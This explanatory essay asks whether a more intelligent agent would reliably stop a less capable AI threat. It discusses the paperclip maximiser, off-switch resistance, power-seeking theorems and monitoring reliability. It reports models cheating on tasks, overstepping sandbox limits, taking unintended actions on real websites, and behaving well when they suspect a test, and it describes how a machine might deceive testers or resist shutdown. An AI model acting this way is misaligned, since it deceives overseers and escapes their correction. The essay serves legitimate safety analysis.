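# Would a more intelligent agent reliably stop a less capable AI threat?

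## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and people who find the worry overblown often disagree about how much protection intelligence itself provides. The optimistic claim is that a more intelligent agent would reliably stop a less capable AI threat.

An *agent* is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A *threat* is an AI system, or a person using one, whose actions would cause serious harm if nobody stopped them. The *defender* is the person, organisation or AI system trying to stop the threat. To *neutralise* a threat is to detect it and stop it before it does serious harm, so even an excellent investigation afterwards does not count.

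The harm could range from something as ordinary as the theft of a company's records to loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it gets that far.

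### The claim and the reply to it

The case for the claim starts from ordinary experience. A bank's fraud team already knows most of the tricks a first-time fraudster will try, and a chess master does not lose to a beginner. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a machine would have to be clever to be dangerous, and that a clever machine would not wreck the world over a badly worded order. A foolish machine would face cleverer people, or the defensive AI that the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects. Defenders also start with most of the advantages, since they own the computers, have money and the law on their side, and are numerous. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, in which case a machine slightly ahead of its opponents would not gain a decisive lead. A machine with a long secret plan would also have to avoid every alarm, because a single one would be enough to alert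 the defenders.

Critics accept that greater intelligence helps a defender but deny that it is enough to stop the threat reliably. A capable AI with the wrong goal has reasons to keep people from stopping it, and it can use its skill to do so. Bengio and colleagues write that such a system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown. The defender's intelligence does not help if nobody is looking in the right place, or if the one person who understands the warning lacks the authority to act on it. An attacker can also choose the time and the target, so a defender who is more intelligent in general may still be unprepared for a particular attack.

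The critics' position rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a gifted chemist could do equally good chemistry making vaccines or poisons. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build.

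*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with very different goals do, because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly any goal.

### Five steps

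Suppose a company uses an AI agent for its bookkeeping, and late one Friday the agent begins copying customer records to a server abroad. To neutralise this threat, a defender has to get through five steps:

1. **Notice.** Someone, or some program, has to pick out the copying from thousands of legitimate transfers.
2. **Know.** The defender has to have or find the relevant facts: what the agent's job is, whose server that is, which passwords the agent holds.
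3. **Reason.** From those facts the defender has to conclude that this is a theft and no routine backup, and then choose a response that would work. Cancelling the agent's login might. Writing to the software's supplier would not.
4. **Have the means.** The defender needs the administrator's password, or the authority to make someone else use it.
5. **Act in time.** All of this has to happen before the records are gone.

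Intelligence helps most with the steps in the middle of the list, which are finding facts and especially reasoning from them. It helps somewhat with noticing, though even a very intelligent person notices nothing while asleep. It is little help in getting a password on the Friday night itself. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that intelligent people prepare by installing the alarm in March and agreeing in advance who may shut the system down. That is true of the people who did prepare, but we would need evidence to know how many do.

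### How much "reliably" demands

If a defender manages each of the five steps 90% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of managing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To manage all five 99% of the time, the defender would have to manage each step about 99.8% of the time.

Even a very good defender is likely to miss at least one threat if it faces enough of them. A defender that stops any given threat with 99% probability has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent threats (0.99 to the hundredth power). To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, it must stop each one with a probability of about 99.9%. If stopping each threat also takes five independent steps, all of which must succeed, each step can fail only about once in 4,700 attempts.

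Real failures are seldom independent. The analyst too tired to see the alarm would probably have misread it as well, so two of the five failures fall on the same night, leaving some other night without one. The table gives the best and worst overall results possible, depending on how the failures coincide, when the success rate of each step, or against each threat, stays the same.

| | Failures coincide completely | Failures are independent | Failures never coincide |
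|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps succeed, at 90% each | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| The defender stops all 100 threats, at 99% each | 99% | 37% | 0% |

For threats, the left-hand column is less reassuring than it looks, because failures can be correlated. If 100 copies of one AI model are all open to the same countermeasure, the defender might have a 99% chance of stopping every copy and a 1% chance of stopping none. The average number that get through is still one, but either all of them get through or none do. Some researchers worry about such correlated failures among AI agents, though Bengio and colleagues found little empirical evidence on this so far.

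Independence can also help the defender. If two monitors each catch 90% of threats and their misses are independent, only 1% of threats get past both. A third such monitor reduces that to 0.1%. A threat missed one day may also be caught the next, if the harm takes that long. This is the optimists' strongest quantitative argument, but it depends on the monitors missing different threats, because a second monitor with the same blind spots as the first adds almost nothing.

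Averages don't capture how a defender does against a hostile agent, which, unlike a storm, may look for the weak point in a defence. If the agent can probe, the 1% of cases that the defender gets wrong become the cases that the defender meets. *Exploitability* is how badly an agent does against the opponent best suited to beat it, as opposed to an average one.

How much reliability is enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. Catching 99% of junk is good for a spam filter, but the same rate is poor where a single miss could do irreversible harm. Bengio and colleagues report that existing techniques for making AI systems more dependable reduce failures but don't yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

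### Who the more intelligent party is

The claim does not specify who would stop the threat. Three quite different candidates appear in the debate, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

Most people take the "more intelligent agent" to be people and their institutions, such as security teams, companies, police forces and governments. A thought experiment about a contest between one machine and a state is relevant to this version because it sets a single very intelligent agent against many ordinary ones with weapons and tax revenue. Studies of how well highly intelligent people reason and make decisions are also relevant, as are existing plans for stopping a *rogue AI*, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

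The defender might instead be *a trusted AI*, which can watch at a speed and scale that no human team could match. Several cases bear on this version. Experiments on language models test whether a system can retrieve and use what it knows when it matters. Chess engines that start a game without one of their pieces show how far superior skill makes up for inferior resources, which matters whether the defender or the attacker has fewer. A Go program far stronger than any human lost to a weak opponent who had found its blind spot. AI attack and defence on computer networks is the case closest to the report's question. In all of these cases the defender's trustworthiness is assumed, but a company that uses one copy of a model to guard another has to ask what justifies that assumption.

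In the third version, the more intelligent agent is *the suspect AI itself*, and there is no outside defender. For its intelligence to stop the threat, the AI would have to recognise that its plan is harmful and drop the plan for that reason. The dispute over the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, is about whether a clever enough machine would abandon its plan on these grounds. The orthogonality thesis matters most in this version, since a machine might fully understand that people object and be indifferent to the objection.

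### Intelligence, knowledge, access and power

In everyday speech, a "smart" opponent is one who tends to win. That usage would make it true by definition that a more intelligent agent reliably stops a less capable AI threat, so it helps to distinguish four things.

*Intelligence* is skill at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Bostrom uses the word similarly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and deliberately leaves out wisdom and moral insight. *Knowledge* is what an agent has already learned or can look up. *Access* means the channels through which an agent can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a login, and its permissions to use them. *Power* is the ability to get one's way, and its sources include intelligence, money, legal authority and sheer numbers.

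A superb network engineer without a password can do less to a company's servers than a trainee who has one. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources for itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. They therefore treat the risk of losing control as depending on three things together: what a system can do, whether it tends to use those abilities harmfully, and whether people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

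*Capability* is what an agent can bring about in a given setting with its skill, knowledge, tools and access. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between two opposed agents. The original claim compares the defender's intelligence with the threat's capability. A defender can be much more intelligent than the threat but less capable, like the engineer without the password. Because capability depends on the setting, a threat that is less capable at most tasks may still be more capable than the defender in the setting where it attacks.

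### How capable AI systems are in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times out of 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were on duty. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

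Outside security, the most common measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March, the longest measured time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between two models released ten weeks apart, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned that the second figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its November update, METR reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially but judgment was lagging behind. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

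A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but it is far too low for a defender. The picture changes considerably at 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI recorded in its internal work, and 41 times Google's. Progress is still fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of its strongest evidence at Anthropic's request, but its conclusions are public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes them as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

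## The paperclip maximiser and whether a clever machine would know better

The best-known example in this debate is a machine that makes paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits it to a 2003 work by Bostrom. Someone gives a highly intelligent machine the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine runs its factory well, then looks for more metal, factories and computers. It keeps people away from its off switch because it can't make paperclips when it is off. Eventually it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

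The machine in the story hates no one and makes no mistakes about how to produce paperclips. The paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out most of what people care about.

### Pinker's dilemma

Steven Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he argues that they assume people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements that still misunderstands a simple request. Pinker says the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker means. An earlier version of the argument, which Popular Science printed as *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adds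 that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by pulling out a pistol only in a television comedy.

The argument that a clever machine would know better is strongest as a dilemma in which the world survives either way. If the machine pursues one goal and is blind to everything else, it is too stupid to succeed, because taking over the world means dealing with suppliers, engineers, lawyers and soldiers, and nobody can do that without understanding what they want. If the machine understands people well enough to outmanoeuvre them, it also understands that whoever asked for paperclips wanted a few boxes for the office.

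Pinker adds that intelligence does not include a will to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers need not design machines that way. He compares fearing that clever machines will want to rule us to fearing that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will start carrying off cattle. He also argues that modern societies do not give untested equipment unrestricted control, and points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

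### Whether a foolish machine is harmless

Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of its own domain. If he is right, a machine can be superb at one thing and hopeless at another, and it may not be good at reading people's intentions. His own description therefore weakens the claim that a machine too foolish to understand us would also be too foolish to hurt us. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI judgment lags behind other abilities fits this account fairly well. A system that breaks into computer networks as easily as the latest OpenAI models did in AISI's test could seriously harm a hospital even if it could not take over the world to make paperclips. The dilemma is strongest against a total takeover, which would require competence at nearly everything, but most threats require much less.

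Companies do test their models, but the safety record that Pinker cites came largely from engineers and governments studying past accidents and changing the designs. That method suits accidents that a society can survive and learn from. Testing also assumes that a machine will behave in use as it does in the test. A machine that had something to hide and could recognise a test would behave well until the test was over, so in this respect more intelligence in the machine makes the defender's job harder. Even Thorstad (2026), a critic of the catastrophe argument, grants in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system bent on disempowering people would hardly serve its goals by announcing them.

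### Understanding what people want and caring about it

The other half of the dilemma has held up well in one respect. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) gave the example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible. The passenger might arrive covered in vomit and in trouble with the law unless the car had also been given a long list of other values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer fast, only for it to give everyone on Earth tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available. It refused to infect anyone, on the grounds that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and end suffering. Language models are not much like the literal-minded genie, and Pinker was right that skill with language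 brings a grasp of what speakers mean.

However, the exchange shows only how a model answers when someone asks. The main objection to Pinker is that understanding what people want differs from caring about it. A con artist understands the victim's hopes very well. A machine that cared only about paperclips could know exactly what its owner had meant and use that knowledge to predict when the owner would try to switch it off. Torres compares people to ants in the path of a housing development, where the builders bear the ants no malice but would destroy the anthill to build the houses.

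Pinker's remark about conflicting goals doesn't close this gap, because an agent can only weigh the goals it has. Pinker writes in the same essay that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. He uses it to show that intelligence doesn't make an agent want to dominate people, but the same reasoning implies that intelligence doesn't make an agent want to spare them either.

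Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis, or at least how others use it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for catastrophe relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". When people say that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, they mean *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with only instrumental intelligence is like a chess program, which plays superbly but cannot consider anything outside the game. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, just as a person brought up to count grains of sand could realise that there are better ways to spend a life.

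The chess comparison is out of date. AI agents now write software, browse the web and attack networks, so their intelligence, whatever kind it is, is evidently not confined to one narrow task. The point about reflection is harder to answer. One reply is that reflecting on a goal requires a standard to judge it by. The sand-counter gives up counting because she also cares about her friends, her health or her neighbours' opinion. A machine whose only standard was the number of paperclips would reflect and conclude that caring about people meant fewer paperclips. Müller and Cannon consider several ways in which a general intelligence might fail to become ethical: it might be unable or unwilling to reflect on its goals, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act. They answer that humans do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, which is true but far from showing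 that a more intelligent agent would do so reliably.

An older argument for the same conclusion has two premises. The first is that moral claims are facts, which a more intelligent agent should be better at discovering. The second, which some philosophers hold, is that nobody can recognise a moral reason without having some motivation to act on it. Both must be true for intelligence to make a machine safe, and the second is very controversial. Followers of Hume deny it because they think facts about how things are give an agent no reason to act unless it already values something.

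Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can overreach too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against arguing that people are likely to build a clever machine with terrible goals just because one is possible. The possibility shows that intelligence alone guarantees nothing about a machine's goals, but it doesn't show how often things will go wrong.

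### Why the inference comes so easily

People tend to think that a clever machine would know better, even if nobody gives them an argument for it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They report 3,895 participants, although the samples they list add up to 3,913. In one study, participants read that experts had rated the intelligence of a man called Tom, or of a system called OmegaAI, as extremely high or very low. Participants expected more morality when the rating was high. In another study, Tom's intelligence rose from very low to superhuman after he took a pill, or OmegaAI's did after a breakthrough in machine learning. Ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the rise for OmegaAI was 0.9 points larger.

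Myers and Everett separated *moral competence* (understanding and predicting what people consider wrong) from *moral motivation* (caring about harm, fairness and helping others). They did this because knowing right from wrong takes some intelligence, so participants might have meant only that a clever machine would know more about morality. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to be more morally motivated. In the study that rated each agent before and after its intelligence increased, the effect on moral motivation was 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI, which is large by the usual conventions, and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose by a similar amount, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

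Ratings of danger were less consistent. Extra intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in some studies, slightly less dangerous in others, and made no difference in others, so participants evidently didn't reason that a smarter machine must be safer. Most participants were British, and they were judging short, invented descriptions. Their opinions can't settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true. But the studies suggest that the intuitive appeal of "it would know better" is weak evidence for that claim, since people infer goodwill from skill even when the description mentions only skill.

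### What training does

A better answer to the objection about caring starts from how companies make AI systems. Training shapes a model's skills and goals together. Developers don't pick the goals at random from all possible goals or add them to a finished system. A language model learns its skills from an enormous body of human writing, which is full of people's opinions about what matters, and its developers then reward the answers and actions that people approve of.

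Two things can go wrong. One is *reward misspecification*, where the developers reward something that only resembles what they want. In a case Thorstad recounts, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a goal that worked well in training leads to the wrong behaviour in a new setting. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value keys themselves, and in a setting with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, whereas a model that has learned from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and that broader training leaves less room for such errors. Thorstad also argues that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

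This is a serious argument, and it explains why we haven't seen a machine that behaves like the literal-minded genie. It doesn't show that training shapes goals as well as it shapes skill. Trainers can spot a lack of skill at once when code doesn't run, but a bad motive shows only when the model has something to gain from acting on it, and they see few of those occasions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a further difficulty. If developers give negative feedback whenever they see a model seeking power, it might learn to do so discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely, because seeking power often leads to results that earn a reward. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment on language models playing games, in which training shaped the models' goals in the wrong direction. The models that researchers had fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward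 took the most power-seeking actions.

### The off switch

If training leaves a machine's goal slightly wrong, the error might not matter much as long as people can always switch the machine off and try again. But the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and Bostrom, in 2012, gave reasons to think that the machine would resist being switched off. Their argument applies to an *optimiser*, an agent that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal.

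1. Take an optimiser with some harmless goal, such as fetching coffee.
2. It can foresee what its off switch does. If someone presses the switch, the machine stops and the coffee doesn't arrive.
3. So it serves its goal better if nobody presses the switch. In Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.
4. Nearly any other goal could take the place of coffee. This is instrumental convergence, applied to the off switch.
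5. If a machine can keep people from pressing the switch at little cost to its goal, it will. A more capable machine has more ways of doing so, and one of them is persuading people that there is no need to press it.

None of these steps requires ambition, rivalry, fear of death or a wish to dominate, so Pinker's point about natural selection, although correct, doesn't refute the argument. The machine needs only a task and an understanding that being switched off would stop it from completing that task.

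The argument is weakest at its last step, which infers what the machine will do from what would be useful to it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help with most of a person's aims, yet few people set out to become one, because the attempt demands too much. Thorstad could use more money too, but has scruples that rule out robbing a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it.

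Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a coffee and cares about nothing else, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press its off switch on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it disables the switch, with a 1% risk of spilling the coffee, its expected score is 0.99, so it disables the switch. Now suppose the robot also dislikes overriding people, and doing so lowers its score by *c*. Its expected score for disabling the switch is then 0.99 − *c*, so it leaves the switch alone whenever *c* is more than 0.09.

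Here conflicting goals restrain the robot as Pinker argues, and even a mild dislike of overriding people is enough. But that dislike has to grow with the stakes. If the robot stood to lose something worth a thousand coffees, the dislike would have to be about a thousand times as strong. Thorstad calls the dangerous case "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question, so we can't tell from the off-switch argument alone.

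Real systems may not be optimisers in the required sense, either. Tarsney assumes for the purpose of analysis that an agent maximises the expected value of its outcomes, but is sceptical of arguments that every sufficiently refined agent must do so. If a model has high *error-incoherence*, meaning that much of its error comes from inconsistency rather than a steady lean towards one wrong answer, it may not stick to any goal long enough to defend it. Bostrom's argument also has a philosophical gap. It needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

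### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom made in words. A toy example shows most of the idea. A machine has two buttons. The left button shuts it down for good. The right button leads to a room where the machine can choose one of three other permanent outcomes. We don't know what the machine values, so we assign each of the four outcomes a value at random. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie behind the right button, so the right button is the better choice three times in four. With 999 outcomes behind the right button, shutdown would be best one time in a thousand.

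Turner and colleagues work with a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as any rule could. They take any assignment of rewards and shuffle which state gets which reward. Suppose the futures that one action leads to include a relabelled copy of all the futures that another leads to, as the three outcomes in the room include a stand-in for shutdown. If the agent can't reach either set of futures another way, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more futures as favour the action with fewer.

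They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts optimally. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The formula averages over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the toy example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

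Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run, most shuffles of the rewards make it optimal to avoid any particular dead end, as long as other resting places are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward schemes therefore favour survival, even if they have nothing to do with the game's real score. Some people, like Pinker, suspect that fears about power-seeking machines project human psychology onto them. Turner and colleagues answer that the tendency comes from the layout of the options, whatever the agent is like inside.

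The assumptions are demanding. The agent must be optimal, the set of states must be finite, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. Shutdown must be a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so real goals are not drawn at random. They conjecture, but don't prove, that powerful agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

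### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad's neatest objection is to how the theorem counts futures. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland now offers more futures than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most agents would go there. In the toy example, if there were a hundred ways of being switched off that differed only in the pattern on the screen, the right button would lead to the best of the 103 outcomes less than 3% of the time. Defenders of the theorem can accept that result, in which case engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then the number of states a choice leads to no longer predicts what the agent will do.

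A second objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Somebody who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling this person's values would favour a crime, and that majority grows as more possible crimes are listed. It doesn't follow that a decent person is decent by luck, or that listing another crime makes one more likely. Upbringing explains the person's values, and Thorstad thinks training could likewise explain a machine's. This seems right, though incomplete. Treating a machine's goals as a random draw describes an observer's ignorance of them, and evidence about how it was trained should reduce that ignorance.

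Thorstad also objects that the theorem proves the wrong thing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and avoiding shutdown falls far short of that. But avoiding shutdown is already a serious problem for a defender. Someone trying to stop a bookkeeping agent from copying customer records needs to know whether it will resist, even if it would never try to disempower humanity.

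Gallow also starts from random desires but finds less convergence than Bostrom did. An ideally rational agent with such desires leans towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires, and leave more choices for later. Gallow found no lean towards survival, resources or better technology as such. These leanings may also be slight, because Gallow counts any act as favoured if the agent picks it from *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the part about protecting desires, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

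One reply to Gallow is that Bostrom's claim is about kinds of plan. Making money could be the first step in most of the good plans, even if each of any two particular plans is as likely as the other to be better. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that it counts in favour of an early step if many later plans begin with it, but added that such a step also leaves more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger. Gallow thought the assumption most open to challenge was the one about how to spread probability over desires, and Thorstad's objection about upbringing also leads to that assumption.

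Tarsney offers a partial defence, in which an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. Under several precise definitions of "larger", an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But no definition ranks every pair of choices, because which choice gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees it one of them, while the boost gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome, while the veto gives it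 1/3.

These difficulties matter less the more power an agent could gain. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well by almost any goal, so Tarsney expects most optimisers to favour seeking near-absolute power unless they are already well off or the attempt would badly set back their goals. The argument supports few predictions about a world with many agents, where even the strongest can't hope for that much power. The writer Richard Hanania doubts that a single machine could gain such a position against a modern state. If he is right, there is also less reason to expect a machine to try. Tarsney also notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so the precise odds hardly matter.

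### Whether more capable models misbehave less

The theorem doesn't settle the outcome, which depends on the goals that training produces, but there is now some evidence about how trained models behave. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
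|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results appear to support Pinker. The three models that cheated least are from the three leading companies' newest generation of models, and Google's newer model cheated about an eighth as often as its older one. Myers and Everett also cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which more capable models agreed more closely with human moral intuitions.

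But the companies improved their training and their models' skills at the same time, so a simple comparison can't separate the two. Some details suggest that training made the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both belong to the leading group, yet one cheated ten times as often as the other, and a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain that. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Mythos 5 overstepped the limits in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, in 3.3%.

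Mythos 5 is a difficult case for the view that a clever machine would know better, because it was highly capable and still overstepped in well over a third of the scenarios. The rate fell twelvefold between two versions of the same model. A change in training could easily explain that fall, whereas explaining it by intelligence would require a leap in ability between the versions. Myers and Everett likewise attribute the good behaviour of capable models in general to deliberate and expensive safety work. They write that capable models which never had that training, or lost it through later fine-tuning, don't behave as well. A cleaner test would compare copies of one model with and without the safety training, and then models of different ability with the same training. Capability probably helps indirectly, since a model that can't tell cheating from an ingenious solution can hardly learn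 to avoid cheating.

Low rates are also harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well under those conditions may have good values, or it may be behaving well because it thinks it is being watched. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, outside the test environment.

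Even taken at face value, the best of these figures falls short of reliable behaviour. If ordinary work resembled Gray Swan's scenarios and the runs were independent, a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, would have a chance of over 98%.

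## One machine against a state, and how much power intelligence buys

A machine acting on the wrong goal would still have to defeat whoever opposed it. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), Richard Hanania gave the paperclip maximiser about the hardest opponent available. He asked how a program on a computer in Silicon Valley could end up turning the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party into paperclips. He called himself a complete novice on AI and asked readers to tell him where he was wrong. Many did, and he changed his mind about part of the argument.

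Hanania argues in his essay that most problems are either too easy or too hard for *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more an agent achieves for each added amount of intelligence, to stay high. Discussions of superintelligence often assume instead that power keeps rising along a line from a fly to an ape, a human and a machine. Someone who already understands why 5 × 5 is 25 gains nothing on that problem from being more intelligent. On a much harder problem, how the United States could bring democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 would give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He thinks no amount of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing professional football. In his view, people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow band of problems that some humans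 can solve and others can't.

Overthrowing a government seems to belong among the very hard problems. The machine could hardly deduce a plan from the laws of physics, so it would have to practise in simulation, as chess programs do when they play themselves. That works in chess because the simulated game is the same as the real one. A simulation of China, for example, would be only a model, and the machine would have to check it against the real country. To run such checks freely, it would need the control it was trying to gain. Hanania adds that people are bad at modelling societies, and that the difficulty grows faster than the number of people. Doubling a party from three guests to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen.

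The machine might not need a master plan. It could outwit the engineers who might switch it off, then the company, then larger opponents as the chance arose. But each opponent would be harder to outwit than the last, and fooling a few engineers is poor evidence that it could fool a state. This approach would also take time, during which people could adjust and build other AIs to deal with the machine. Hanania concludes that a machine that foresaw all this might settle for making its company more efficient, as its owners wanted.

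Delay gives opponents time to gather only if they know about the machine, a condition the essay leaves out. If nobody has noticed the machine, a year of delay may give it more money and access while its future opponents do nothing.

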